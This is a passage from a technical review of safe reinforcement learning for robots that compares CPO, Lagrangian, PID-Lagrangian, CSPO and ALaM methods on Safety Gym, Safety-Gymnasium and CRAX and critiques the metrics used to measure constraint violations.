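If PPO averages 100 unsafe steps per episode, for example, a policy that averages 40 has a normalised violation of (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2. A policy below the limit scores 0, however far below it is, so random variation between runs can only raise the average violation. Two runs that end with costs of 20 and 30 have a mean cost of 25, but their violations before normalisation are 0 and 5, which average 2.5. For this reason, Ray and colleagues accept an average violation that is zero to within noise.

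Safety Gym ranks any agent that breaks its limit below every agent that meets it. When two agents meet the limit after the same amount of training, one dominates the other if it has a higher return and no higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate and no lower return.

### The 2019 results

These are end-of-training averages over all 18 environments and three seeds. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) is the unconstrained method that CPO extends.

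| Method | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it, but they earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. The averages also hide large differences between robots:

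| Robot | CPO: return | CPO: violation | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

On Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by more than PPO but by less than TRPO, which scored 1.513. TRPO-Lagrangian kept Doggo safe but made almost no progress on the tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero. Both still beat CPO under the ranking rule, which is reasonable if violations are unacceptable, but this doesn't show that either method can teach a legged robot to do useful tasks safely.

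The normalisation can also mislead. CPO's violation was 0.757 at level 1 and 0.428 at level 2, which makes it look safer at the level with more hazards. But PPO's cost is much higher at level 2, so the same fraction represents more unsafe steps. If PPO's cost were 60 at level 1 and 200 at level 2, CPO's scores would correspond to costs of about 51 and 100.

### What the comparison can establish about CPO

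The 2017 experiments favoured CPO over primal-dual optimisation, a method similar to TRPO-Lagrangian, mainly because the primal-dual method exceeded its cost limit during training. In Safety Gym, however, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate over the whole of training was less than half of CPO's, so it was safer than CPO during learning as well as in its final policy.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than those in earlier tests. CPO received the exact cost of each step it took, but it had to predict the cost of its next policy from 30 or 60 episodes, compared with more than 3,000 in Point-Gather. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9.

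Small samples cannot fully explain the difference, because the Lagrangian methods learned from batches of the same size. The difference probably arises because a Lagrangian method's penalty weight keeps rising while the measured cost exceeds the limit, so it eventually compensates for a consistent error in the predicted cost. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update and can repeat the same error. The 2019 experiments did not test this explanation.

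Ray and colleagues also left out cost shaping, the learned failure predictor that had helped CPO keep to its limits in 2017. The Safety Gym results therefore show only that CPO without shaping misses its limits in these environments. Shaping would probably have lowered the cost, but it is unknown whether it would have lowered it enough, particularly on Doggo. Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at their best.

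Later comparisons mostly use Safety-Gymnasium, a successor that Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023 with more robots and tasks, including some that limit a robot's speed. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on it with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. On the four navigation tasks, CPO's final costs were 33.3 (on CarButton), 27.4, 25.0 and 26.9, and PPO-Lagrangian's were 25.8, 26.8, 24.1 and 22.0. CPO's cost was again higher on every task, but outside CarButton it exceeded the limit by at most 2.4.

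With a limit of zero, the evidence conflicts. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared eight algorithms, including an unconstrained baseline, all built on the same TRPO core. Lagrangian methods were safest overall, while CPO and its relative PCPO kept more of the reward but had higher costs, especially on robots with many joints. On Safety-Gymnasium, however, Wagner and colleagues found that CPO had a lower cost than both PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on all seven of their tasks, though its reward was negative on five. They point out that when the limit is zero, a Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never below the limit. Results then depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value, which may explain some of the disagreement. The 2019 ranking is good evidence about those implementations at a limit of 25, but it does not settle which type of algorithm is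 safer.

### Runs with the same cost rate

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a training run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Suppose that every episode has 1,000 steps and the limit is 25:

| Cost of each episode | Cost rate | Average excess over the limit | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0% |
| Alternates between 0 and 50 | 0.025 | 12.5 | 50% |
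| 100 for the first tenth of training, then 15 | 0.0235 | 7.5 | 10% |

The steady run and the alternating run have the same cost rate, but the alternating run exceeds the limit by 25 in half of its episodes. The run with the dangerous start has the lowest cost rate because its later episodes bring down the average. Training it for longer would lower the rate further without undoing the early harm.

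Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate to the excess because equal total costs usually mean equal risk. This reasoning holds if 50 knocks do twice as much damage as 25. But if the robot can absorb 25 knocks in an episode and breaks at 50, the excess is the better measure.

The excess also depends on how many episodes go into each average. The figure of 12.5 comes from scoring each episode separately. If the costs alternate from one episode to the next and the researcher first averages them in batches of 30, every batch has a mean cost of 25 and the excess is zero. If the policy instead changes between updates, so that a batch of safe episodes follows a batch of unsafe ones, the excess is 12.5 again. Averaging each batch first is correct for a limit on expected cost, which allows variation between episodes of a single policy, but it hides the individual episodes that exceed the limit.

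### Long stretches in a hazard

A robot that clips the edge of a hazard 25 times has the same episodic cost as one that sits inside it for 25 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that distinguishes these cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They argue that long violations do more harm than short ones and teach the agent less about where the unsafe region begins.

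The violation measure is the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in an episode, divided by the episode's length. In a 1,000-step episode, 25 unsafe steps with no two in a row give a value of 0.001, while 25 consecutive ones give 0.025. The highest value in each batch of episodes is then averaged over the batches in each third of training. The published figures use only the worst 10% of batches.

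Their test task, Circle2D, rewards an agent for getting close to the centre of a circular region that is unsafe to enter. On its hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst runs, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, meaning that WCSAC spent longer unbroken stretches in the unsafe region. But WCSAC ended with a cost of almost zero, while CPO ended at 8.3, above the limit of 5.

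A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. On an easier level of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take a short route through the unsafe region. Its EMCC fell to 0.22, the lowest of the five algorithms, but its final cost was 9.4, nearly twice the limit. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve.

Different types of algorithm are also hard to compare, because CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the algorithms that learn from stored experience collected one. The highest value among 20 episodes is usually higher than the value for a single episode, even if the behaviour is identical. With 20 episodes per batch, the worst 10% of batches represent roughly the worst 0.5% of episodes.

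This makes CPO's lower score than WCSAC more convincing, since CPO had the larger batches. But it weakens another of their results, from the Point Circle task in Safety-Gymnasium. SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method that learns from stored experience, had almost twice TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate on that task (0.33 against 0.17) but a much lower EMCC in the last third of training (0.21 against 0.58). Some of that difference may come from the batch sizes.

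### Episodes with no violation

When any violation is serious, the average cost matters less than how often a robot completes an episode without one. Wagner and colleagues call the share of violation-free episodes the safety probability. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO and PCPO had the same average cost, but PCPO's violations were concentrated in fewer episodes. Each of those episodes had about 95 unsafe steps, compared with about 56 for SB-TRPO.

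Their second measure, safe reward, is the average return over all episodes after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero. A policy can no longer score well by earning its reward in dangerous episodes:

| Method on Point Goal | Ordinary reward | Safe reward | Episodes with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 0.95 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 2.2 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 1.3 | 47% |
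| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 1.6 | 68% |
| CPO | −1.5 | −1.3 | 86% |

CUP has the highest ordinary reward, but most of it came from unsafe episodes. FOCOPS has the highest safe reward even though two-thirds of its episodes included a violation, so reports of safe reward should include the safety probability.

CPO's figures show a flaw in the safe reward measure. It replaces the return of an unsafe episode with zero, so violations raise the score of a policy whose returns are negative. Wagner and colleagues partly address this by excluding methods with a negative safe reward when they pick the safest one. Both measures also count an episode with one unsafe step the same as an episode with a thousand.

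In the same experiments, Wagner and colleagues raised the limit for the other algorithms from 0 to 15. Those algorithms then became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward.

### How often the limit breaks, and for how long

Belouadah and colleagues measure how often violations happen and how well the policy recovers from them. Violation frequency is the share of training epochs (rounds of data collection and updates) in which the average cost exceeds the limit. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost returns to the limit, and reward preservation is how much reward the policy keeps while it recovers. On three locomotion tasks, their algorithm, CSPO, took 2.3 to 7.5 epochs on average to recover, depending on the task and on how sharply the cost responded to changes in the policy. It lost almost no reward while recovering.

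Two runs with the same violation frequency can differ in time to safety. One may exceed its limit every other epoch and recover after one epoch each time, while another may stay above the limit for half of training and then recover once. Neither metric captures the size of a violation, so a policy whose cost hovers between 24.9 and 25.1 can have a violation frequency of 50% under a limit of 25.

Belouadah and colleagues start counting only after the first 30% of training. This keeps the results from depending on how badly an untrained policy behaves, but it leaves out the period that matters most for a robot learning in the real world. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, CPO's longest unsafe stretches mostly came in the first third of training.

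### CRAX: the results in June 2026

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. At its peak, it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. It has eight tasks with three levels each. Some tasks resemble those in Safety Gym, while others require a humanoid to crouch under a low ceiling or a six-legged robot to walk with some of its feet off the ground.

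Seven safe methods and PPO were trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds, and each final policy was tested over 128 episodes. The cost limit was 25. In the table, the winner on each task and level is the method with the highest reward among those that met the limit.

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins out of 24 | Met the limit | Highest cost on any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 8 | 71% | 29.0 |
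| FOCOPS | Imitates the best constrained policy near the current one | 6 | 83% | 32.5 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward steps and cost steps | 3 | 58% | 36.3 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% | 25.3 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% | 1,244.7 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier with a controller | 1 | 79% | 26.5 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate | 1 | 50% | 418.0 |
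| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 1 | 25% | 480.5 |

Tomilin and colleagues did not test CPO, so CRAX cannot settle the 2019 question. FOCOPS is the closest relative in the table.

The share of tasks on which a method met the limit exaggerates some differences. PPOSauté missed the limit on 18 of the 24 tasks, by as much as 455. PPOPID missed it on five, but never by more than 1.5, and PPOLag missed it once, with a cost of 25.3. Most of the methods that adjust to the measured cost therefore finish at or near the limit, and they differ more in reward. On level 2 of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost of 24.6, while PPOLag earned 16.7 with a cost of 7.3.

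A win can also be weak evidence that a method handles constraints well. PPO ignores cost, and both of its wins came on tasks where it stayed within the limit anyway. On the hardest level of the six-legged task, P3O won with a reward of 0.1, because every method that met the limit had learned to do almost nothing. PPO earned 15.6 there, with a cost of 135.9. The limit of 25 is also stricter on some tasks than others, because episodes last 200 steps on one task and 2,000 on others.

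The reward rankings depend on settings unrelated to safety. PPO-based methods use a parameter called the clip to limit how far each update can change an action's probability. On Point Push, lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, well above FOCOPS, while their costs stayed within about one unit of the limit. FOCOPS's lead on that task in the main results may therefore be due more to the clip setting than to how it handles constraints.

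Tomilin and colleagues also trained every method 20 times on the eight easiest tasks to measure how much the number of seeds matters. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean, and with five seeds about 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they were. Safety Gym used three seeds, so its results for individual environments deserve caution. But its main comparison averages 54 runs per method, and the gap between CPO's violation of 0.593 and the Lagrangian methods' roughly 0.02 is probably too large to be due to chance.

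All of these results come from agents that receive exact measurements of their surroundings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave four of the methods small camera images instead, none of them learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less and no longer met the limit reliably. The cost signal was as accurate as before, but the agents could see less clearly which actions would lead to a cost.

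Finally, Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation, which is the average excess over all of training, divided by the limit. The alternating run in the earlier example would score 0.5. They compared four methods on the easiest level. P3O had the most wins overall, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method broke the limit, except Point Circle. On the task that limits a humanoid's speed, P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy was safe. PPOLag and PPOPID had similar final results, but PPOPID had less cumulative violation on every task where either broke the limit.

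## PID Lagrangian methods: adjusting the penalty as a controller would

In the CRAX tests, PPOLag and PPOPID ended with similar costs, but PPOPID exceeded its cost limit by less during training. Both are Lagrangian methods, which learn the penalty weight, and they differ mainly in how they adjust it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) introduced PPOPID's rule in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, after noticing that the usual rule behaves like a badly tuned controller.

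### From a limit to a price

A Lagrangian method combines the reward, the cost and the limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds its cost limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J(π). The policy with the highest worst-case L is therefore the best feasible policy, and we can search for it without imposing the cost limit as a separate constraint.

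The dual problem reverses the order. The opponent chooses λ first, and the agent then finds the best policy for that λ. The opponent therefore looks for the λ that minimizes the agent's best L. For the robot at the fork, the agent's best L is 10 − 15λ when λ is below 0.1 (always the short route) and 6 + 25λ when λ is above 0.1 (always the long route). The minimum is 8.5, at λ = 0.1, which equals the reward of the best feasible policy. In general, the dual value can be higher than that reward, and the difference is called the duality gap. Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, so solving the dual gives the optimal reward.

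The dual also gives the direction in which to adjust λ to minimize L. If the cost is above the limit, raising λ lowers L, so λ should go up. If the cost is below the limit, raising λ increases L, so λ should go down. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

### Alternating updates

Lagrangian algorithms alternate between a step for the policy's parameters θ and a step for the multiplier:

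θ ← θ + η ∇( J(π) − λJ_C(π) )

λ ← max( 0, λ + η_λ (J_C(π) − d) ).

The limit d drops out of the first line because it does not depend on the policy. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe learning algorithms, explains that adding these two steps to PPO or TRPO produces PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian. The code in *Lagrangian Methods* from SafePO, a similar library, replaces the ordinary advantage with (A − λA_C)/(1 + λ). If an action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, it scores 0.5 when λ is 0.2, so training makes it more likely, but it scores −0.5 when λ is 1, so training makes it less likely.

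Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Chen Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a single critic on the penalized reward r − λc. This is simple, but the critic's predictions go out of date whenever λ changes. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost because their multiplier can change quickly.

Someone still has to choose the starting value of λ and its step size, and OmniSafe warns that results are sensitive to both.

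### Why the multiplier overshoots

Suppose the limit is 25, the multiplier starts at 0 with a step size of 0.01, and the measured cost over four updates is 45, 35, 25 and 15. The excess is 20, 10, 0 and −10, so the multiplier goes to 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The multiplier is still at its peak when the cost reaches the limit. After the fourth update, the cost is well below the limit, but the penalty is as large as it was when the cost was 45. The policy keeps giving up reward to reduce a cost that is already below the limit, until the multiplier falls far enough for the cost to rise past the limit again.

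As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the running total of past excess. Control engineers call this integral control. The running total keeps growing until the excess changes sign, so in a steady oscillation the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues recognised this lag in their training curves.

The fork shows why the swings may never stop. Let p be the probability of taking the short route, so that the reward is 6 + 4p and the cost is 40p. If both updates happen smoothly over time, and λ changes at the rate α times the excess, then

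p′ = 4 − 40λ and λ′ = α(40p − 25).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

p″ = −40α(40p − 25).

This equation describes a frictionless spring centred on the correct answer, p = 0.625. If λ starts slightly too low, p oscillates around 0.625 forever. John Platt and Alan Barr derived the general version in the 1980s. In most problems, the curvature of the reward and cost functions provides some damping, but at the fork both functions are straight lines, so they provide none.

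### Adding proportional and derivative terms

A PID controller combines three signals: the present error (proportional), its running total (integral) and its rate of change (derivative). With Δ = J_C − d, the update by Stooke and colleagues is

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D ),

where the three K values, called gains, set the strength of each term. If K_P and K_D are 0, this is the ordinary update. Keeping K_I at 0.01 in the earlier example and adding a proportional gain of 0.01 gives:

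| Measured cost | Excess | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 35 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 15 | −10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The penalty is now heaviest while the cost is high, and it has started to fall by the time the cost reaches the limit. In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β adds −1600βp′, a friction force that opposes motion in either direction, so p settles at 0.625.

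The proportional term is not enough on its own. The fork requires a multiplier of 0.1 when the excess is zero, but the proportional term is zero at that point. With K_P = 0.01 and no integral term, the multiplier would stay at 0.1 only if the robot permanently exceeded its limit by 10.

The derivative term raises the penalty before a violation. If the cost rises from 5 to 15 but stays below the limit, an integral that started at zero stays at zero. With K_D = 0.01 and no proportional term, the derivative term still raises the multiplier to 0.1. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never subtracts from the penalty while the policy is recovering.

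Both extra terms amplify noise in the measured cost. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth them over successive updates, and compare the cost with its value 15 updates earlier rather than one update earlier.

### Rescaling reward and cost

A large multiplier also makes the policy gradient large, which can destabilise training. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, as the SafePO code does. This gives the reward gradient a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost gradient λ/(1 + λ), or 10% and 90% at λ = 9. They also rescale the ordinary Lagrangian baseline this way, so the rescaling does not favour their method in the comparison.

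A second adjustment deals with units. If someone multiplies every reward at the fork by 10, the best policy stays the same but the correct multiplier rises from 0.1 to 1, and all the gains have to be ten times larger to produce the same training run. To avoid this, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by

β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

the ratio of the lengths of the two gradients. A multiplier of 1 then always means that reward and cost pull equally hard. They tested this on Point Goal with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the adjustment, the three settings trained very differently. With it, their learning curves were nearly identical.

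### The 2020 experiments

The main experiments compared PPO with an integral-only multiplier against the same algorithm with a proportional term. They used four Safety Gym environments, with different limits:

| Environment | Cost limit |
|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | 25 |
| Car Button, level 1 | 50 |
| Doggo Goal, level 2 | 50 |
| Doggo Button, level 1 | 200 |

Each update used 128 steps from each of 104 parallel simulations, or about 13 episodes of data. Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, tried K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs per setting. They measured safety as the total excess cost over training.

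With integral control alone, costs oscillated or overshot in most Safety Gym environments. Adding a proportional term reduced the total excess cost in all four environments whenever K_I was below 0.1. On Doggo Goal, it removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 0.0001 and achieved a combination of high returns and low total excess cost that no integral-only setting matched.

Raising the integral gain K_I from 0.001 to 0.1 also stopped the oscillations on Doggo Button, but it lowered the final return. The multiplier jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, so the policy often had little opportunity to learn from reward. With K_I at 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier was fairly steady and the return stayed high.

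The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on Doggo Button. In separate runs, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on Point Goal and from 50 to 100 on Car Button. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit, which would give a person monitoring the robot more time to intervene.

These comparisons isolate the effect of the controller well because only the controller differs, but they are weaker evidence of progress over the 2019 benchmark scores. Stooke and colleagues used a recurrent network and looser limits for Doggo, and a limit of 200 allows the robot to behave unsafely a fifth of the time. They also tuned the gains by hand on the tasks they report.

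### Later tests of the gains

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) first measured how much the multiplier matters. In the expanded version of the study, they trained policies on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each. The multiplier that brought the cost to 25 differed from task to task, even though they had balanced the gradients as Stooke and colleagues recommend. Gradient balancing makes the gains independent of the units of reward, but the right multiplier still depends on the task.

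They then compared the best fixed multiplier with the two automatic rules. On the four tasks that limit a robot's speed, the fixed multiplier gave costs between 0.5 and 6.3, far below the limit of 25, while the automatic rules finished between 16.8 and 29.8. On Ant, the fixed multiplier's average return was −2,602, while both automatic rules averaged more than 3,300. On Point Goal, none of the three methods met the limit.

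In the original four-task comparison, the ordinary update matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to how the multiplier changes during training. An automatic multiplier that starts low lets the policy learn the task before the penalty becomes heavy, which a fixed one cannot do.

Spoor and colleagues found that PID control did not consistently beat the ordinary update, and they conclude that it shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains. But their expanded study tests only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. When the two gains are equal, the current excess adds no more to the penalty than one extra update of the running total would, which makes little difference if a swing lasts for dozens of updates. Stooke and colleagues set K_P to 100 times K_I in two of their featured experiments. The Spoor study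 is therefore good evidence that a common default setting has little effect, but weak evidence against strong proportional control.

Other groups have also found the benefit hard to reproduce. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced the method behind PPOSauté, reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. During training on Car Goal, PID control had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more, compared with 64 or more for TRPO-Lagrangian. With several constraints at once, *LOCU* (2026) found that PID control tracked the limits stably only for a narrow range of gains, such as K_I = 0.001. Each multiplier changes the policy, which changes the costs that the other multipliers respond to.

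### CSPO: correcting the policy before the multiplier catches up

CSPO, the method by Belouadah and colleagues whose recovery times appeared in the previous section, keeps the ordinary multiplier update and adds a correction to the policy update. Whenever the predicted cost is above the limit, the policy step uses

λ + α(J_C − d) / ‖∇J_C‖²

in place of λ, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the shortest change in the parameters that would bring the cost back to the limit if the cost were linear. CSPO aims for a fraction α of that change, because the gradient estimates are noisy.

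Suppose the excess is 0.5 and α is 0.3. If the cost gradient has a length of 1, the correction adds 0.15 to the multiplier. If the length is 2, it adds only 0.0375. With a learning rate of 1, either correction removes 0.15 of cost, or 30% of the excess. A fixed gain set for a gradient length of 1 would make the correction four times too large at length 2, while one set for length 2 would give only a quarter of the correction needed at length 1.

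In control terms, CSPO's correction is a proportional term that adjusts its own gain and switches off below the limit. It also responds sooner than PID control, because CSPO recalculates the predicted excess at every gradient step within a batch of rollouts, while the PID multiplier changes once per batch.

The table gives rewards with final costs in brackets, for a limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps:

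| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3134 (24.3) | 3190 (25.3) | 3232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6415 (25.5) | 6417 (26.4) | 6497 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 1841 (24.6) | 2798 (24.2) | 2008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1579 (21.4) | 1692 (7.1) |
| Swimmer | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) | 91 (4.8) |
| CarButton | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) | 0.7 (23.4) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
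| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |

Of the three methods, only CSPO met the cost limit on every task, though most of the other two methods' violations were small. PID control matched or exceeded PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the five locomotion tasks, but lost more than two-thirds of the reward on CarGoal and PointGoal. Controller gains that suit one family of tasks may be wrong for another.

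CSPO also needs tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for locomotion, where violations tend to be sudden, and 0.3 for navigation. They also propose setting α automatically to the excess divided by the limit, capped at 1. CSPO divides by the length of the cost gradient, so it depends on a good estimate of that gradient. They warn that sparse or discontinuous costs make the gradient harder to estimate.

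*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the multiplier rule with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. The method includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases, and it reduced violations by up to 74%.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that L is linear in λ for any given policy. The λ that minimises L is therefore either 0 or the largest value allowed, unless the cost is exactly at the limit. They change the objective so that the best λ can lie between these extremes, and find it with a short numerical search. Their method met its average cost budget in all six settings they report from HASARD, a benchmark in which agents learn from images, and in several it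 beat human players on both reward and cost.

### A separate multiplier for each state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state. If the limit has to hold in each state, that weight can be too high on open floor and too low next to a hazard. Some methods therefore train a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier does.

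Because states share the network's parameters, updating the multiplier for one state can also change it for others. Suppose the multiplier is λ(s) = wφ(s) with one parameter w, where φ is 2 at the edge of a hazard and 1 at a safe spot nearby. The edge exceeds its limit by 1, and the safe spot is exactly at its limit. With a step size of 0.1, the edge's multiplier should rise by 0.1 and the safe spot's should stay the same. Gradient ascent instead raises w by 0.2, which raises the multipliers by 0.4 and 0.2. The safe spot now has an unnecessary penalty, and the edge's multiplier has risen four times as much as intended. Later updates can also erase a correct penalty from a hazard that the policy has stopped visiting.

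The proposed method, ALaM, first calculates a target multiplier for each sampled state, max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), where F(s) is the predicted future cost from that state and ρ is a penalty factor. It then trains the network to reproduce those targets by supervised learning. Unlike the one-parameter example, a larger network can fit different targets for neighbouring states. ALaM also adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which acts on the policy immediately, much as a proportional term does.

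Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds, using the same learning algorithm for all the Lagrangian methods. The single multiplier and the ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control oscillated less but often earned less reward. ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost, and replacing its supervised step with gradient ascent brought back much of the oscillation. ALaM's multipliers rose in the area around an obstacle as the robot's speed increased, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

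In the experiments, the limit on each state's predicted cost was 0.1, because a limit of zero made the policies too cautious. The predictions come from a cost critic, so the limit applies to each state's estimated cost, which may differ from its true cost. ALaM uses the higher of two critics' predictions to reduce the chance of underestimating a risk.

### What holds at convergence, and what happens before it

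The ordinary update does guarantee something about training as a whole. Each update raises the multiplier by at least η_λ times the measured excess, so after K updates

average excess ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (η_λ K).

If the multiplier starts at 0 and ends at 1 after 500 updates with a step size of 0.035, the average measured cost over those updates was at most 0.06 above the limit. This bounds only the average, so it also holds for the run from the previous section that alternates between costs of 0 and 50, and for the frictionless robot at the fork, whose cost averages 25 over each full swing. The bound applies to the measured cost, so if the readings are always 5 too low, the true average can settle 5 above the limit.

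Guarantees about the final policy need more assumptions. Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges, but their proof requires the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. PID control makes the multiplier change faster, so the proof does not cover it. Its extra terms vanish once the cost settles at the limit, so they do not change the solution, but Stooke and colleagues leave to future work a rigorous analysis of whether training reaches that solution.

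Belouadah and colleagues prove that an idealised CSPO approaches a point where the violation is at most ε and no small change to the policy improves the objective. Their bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64. ALaM provably reaches the best feasible policy, but the proof assumes that the network can represent any multiplier function exactly and that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy. Neural network policies do not generally meet the second assumption.

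None of these results limits the cost of an individual policy during training. CPO's bound does in theory, but it was too loose to exclude anything in the earlier example. Spoor and colleagues accept that Lagrangian methods only approach the limit over time, and suggest judging them by the best policy they find, which a developer could then deploy. That is reasonable when training happens in a simulator. They also found that methods that met the limit on average could still produce individual runs that broke it, and they ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

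## MICE: cost estimates from limited rollouts that come out too low

CPO and the Lagrangian methods both act on an estimate of a policy's cost. If the estimate is too low, they can break the cost limit even when they work as designed. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that low estimates are a key cause of violations during training. Its algorithm, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them. MICE addresses only some of the ways cost estimates can go wrong.

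### Four errors in estimating cost

Sampling error comes from judging a policy by a small number of episodes, as in the ten-episode check of the robot at the fork. Larger batches reduce the error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many episodes. If a policy's true average cost is 30 per episode, with a standard deviation of 40, the average cost over a batch of 30 episodes still falls below a limit of 25 about a quarter of the time.

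Truncation error arises when rollouts stop before the episode ends. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and the rollout stops after 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, those 200 steps carry 87% of the total discounted weight, but only 20% of the undiscounted weight. A limit on the number of unsafe steps is undiscounted, so the learner has to predict most of the cost. If the limit is 25 and the policy takes 30 unsafe steps, spread evenly through the episode, the rollout contains 6 of them. If the cost critic predicts only 60% of the other 24, the estimated total is 20.4 and the policy appears to meet the limit.

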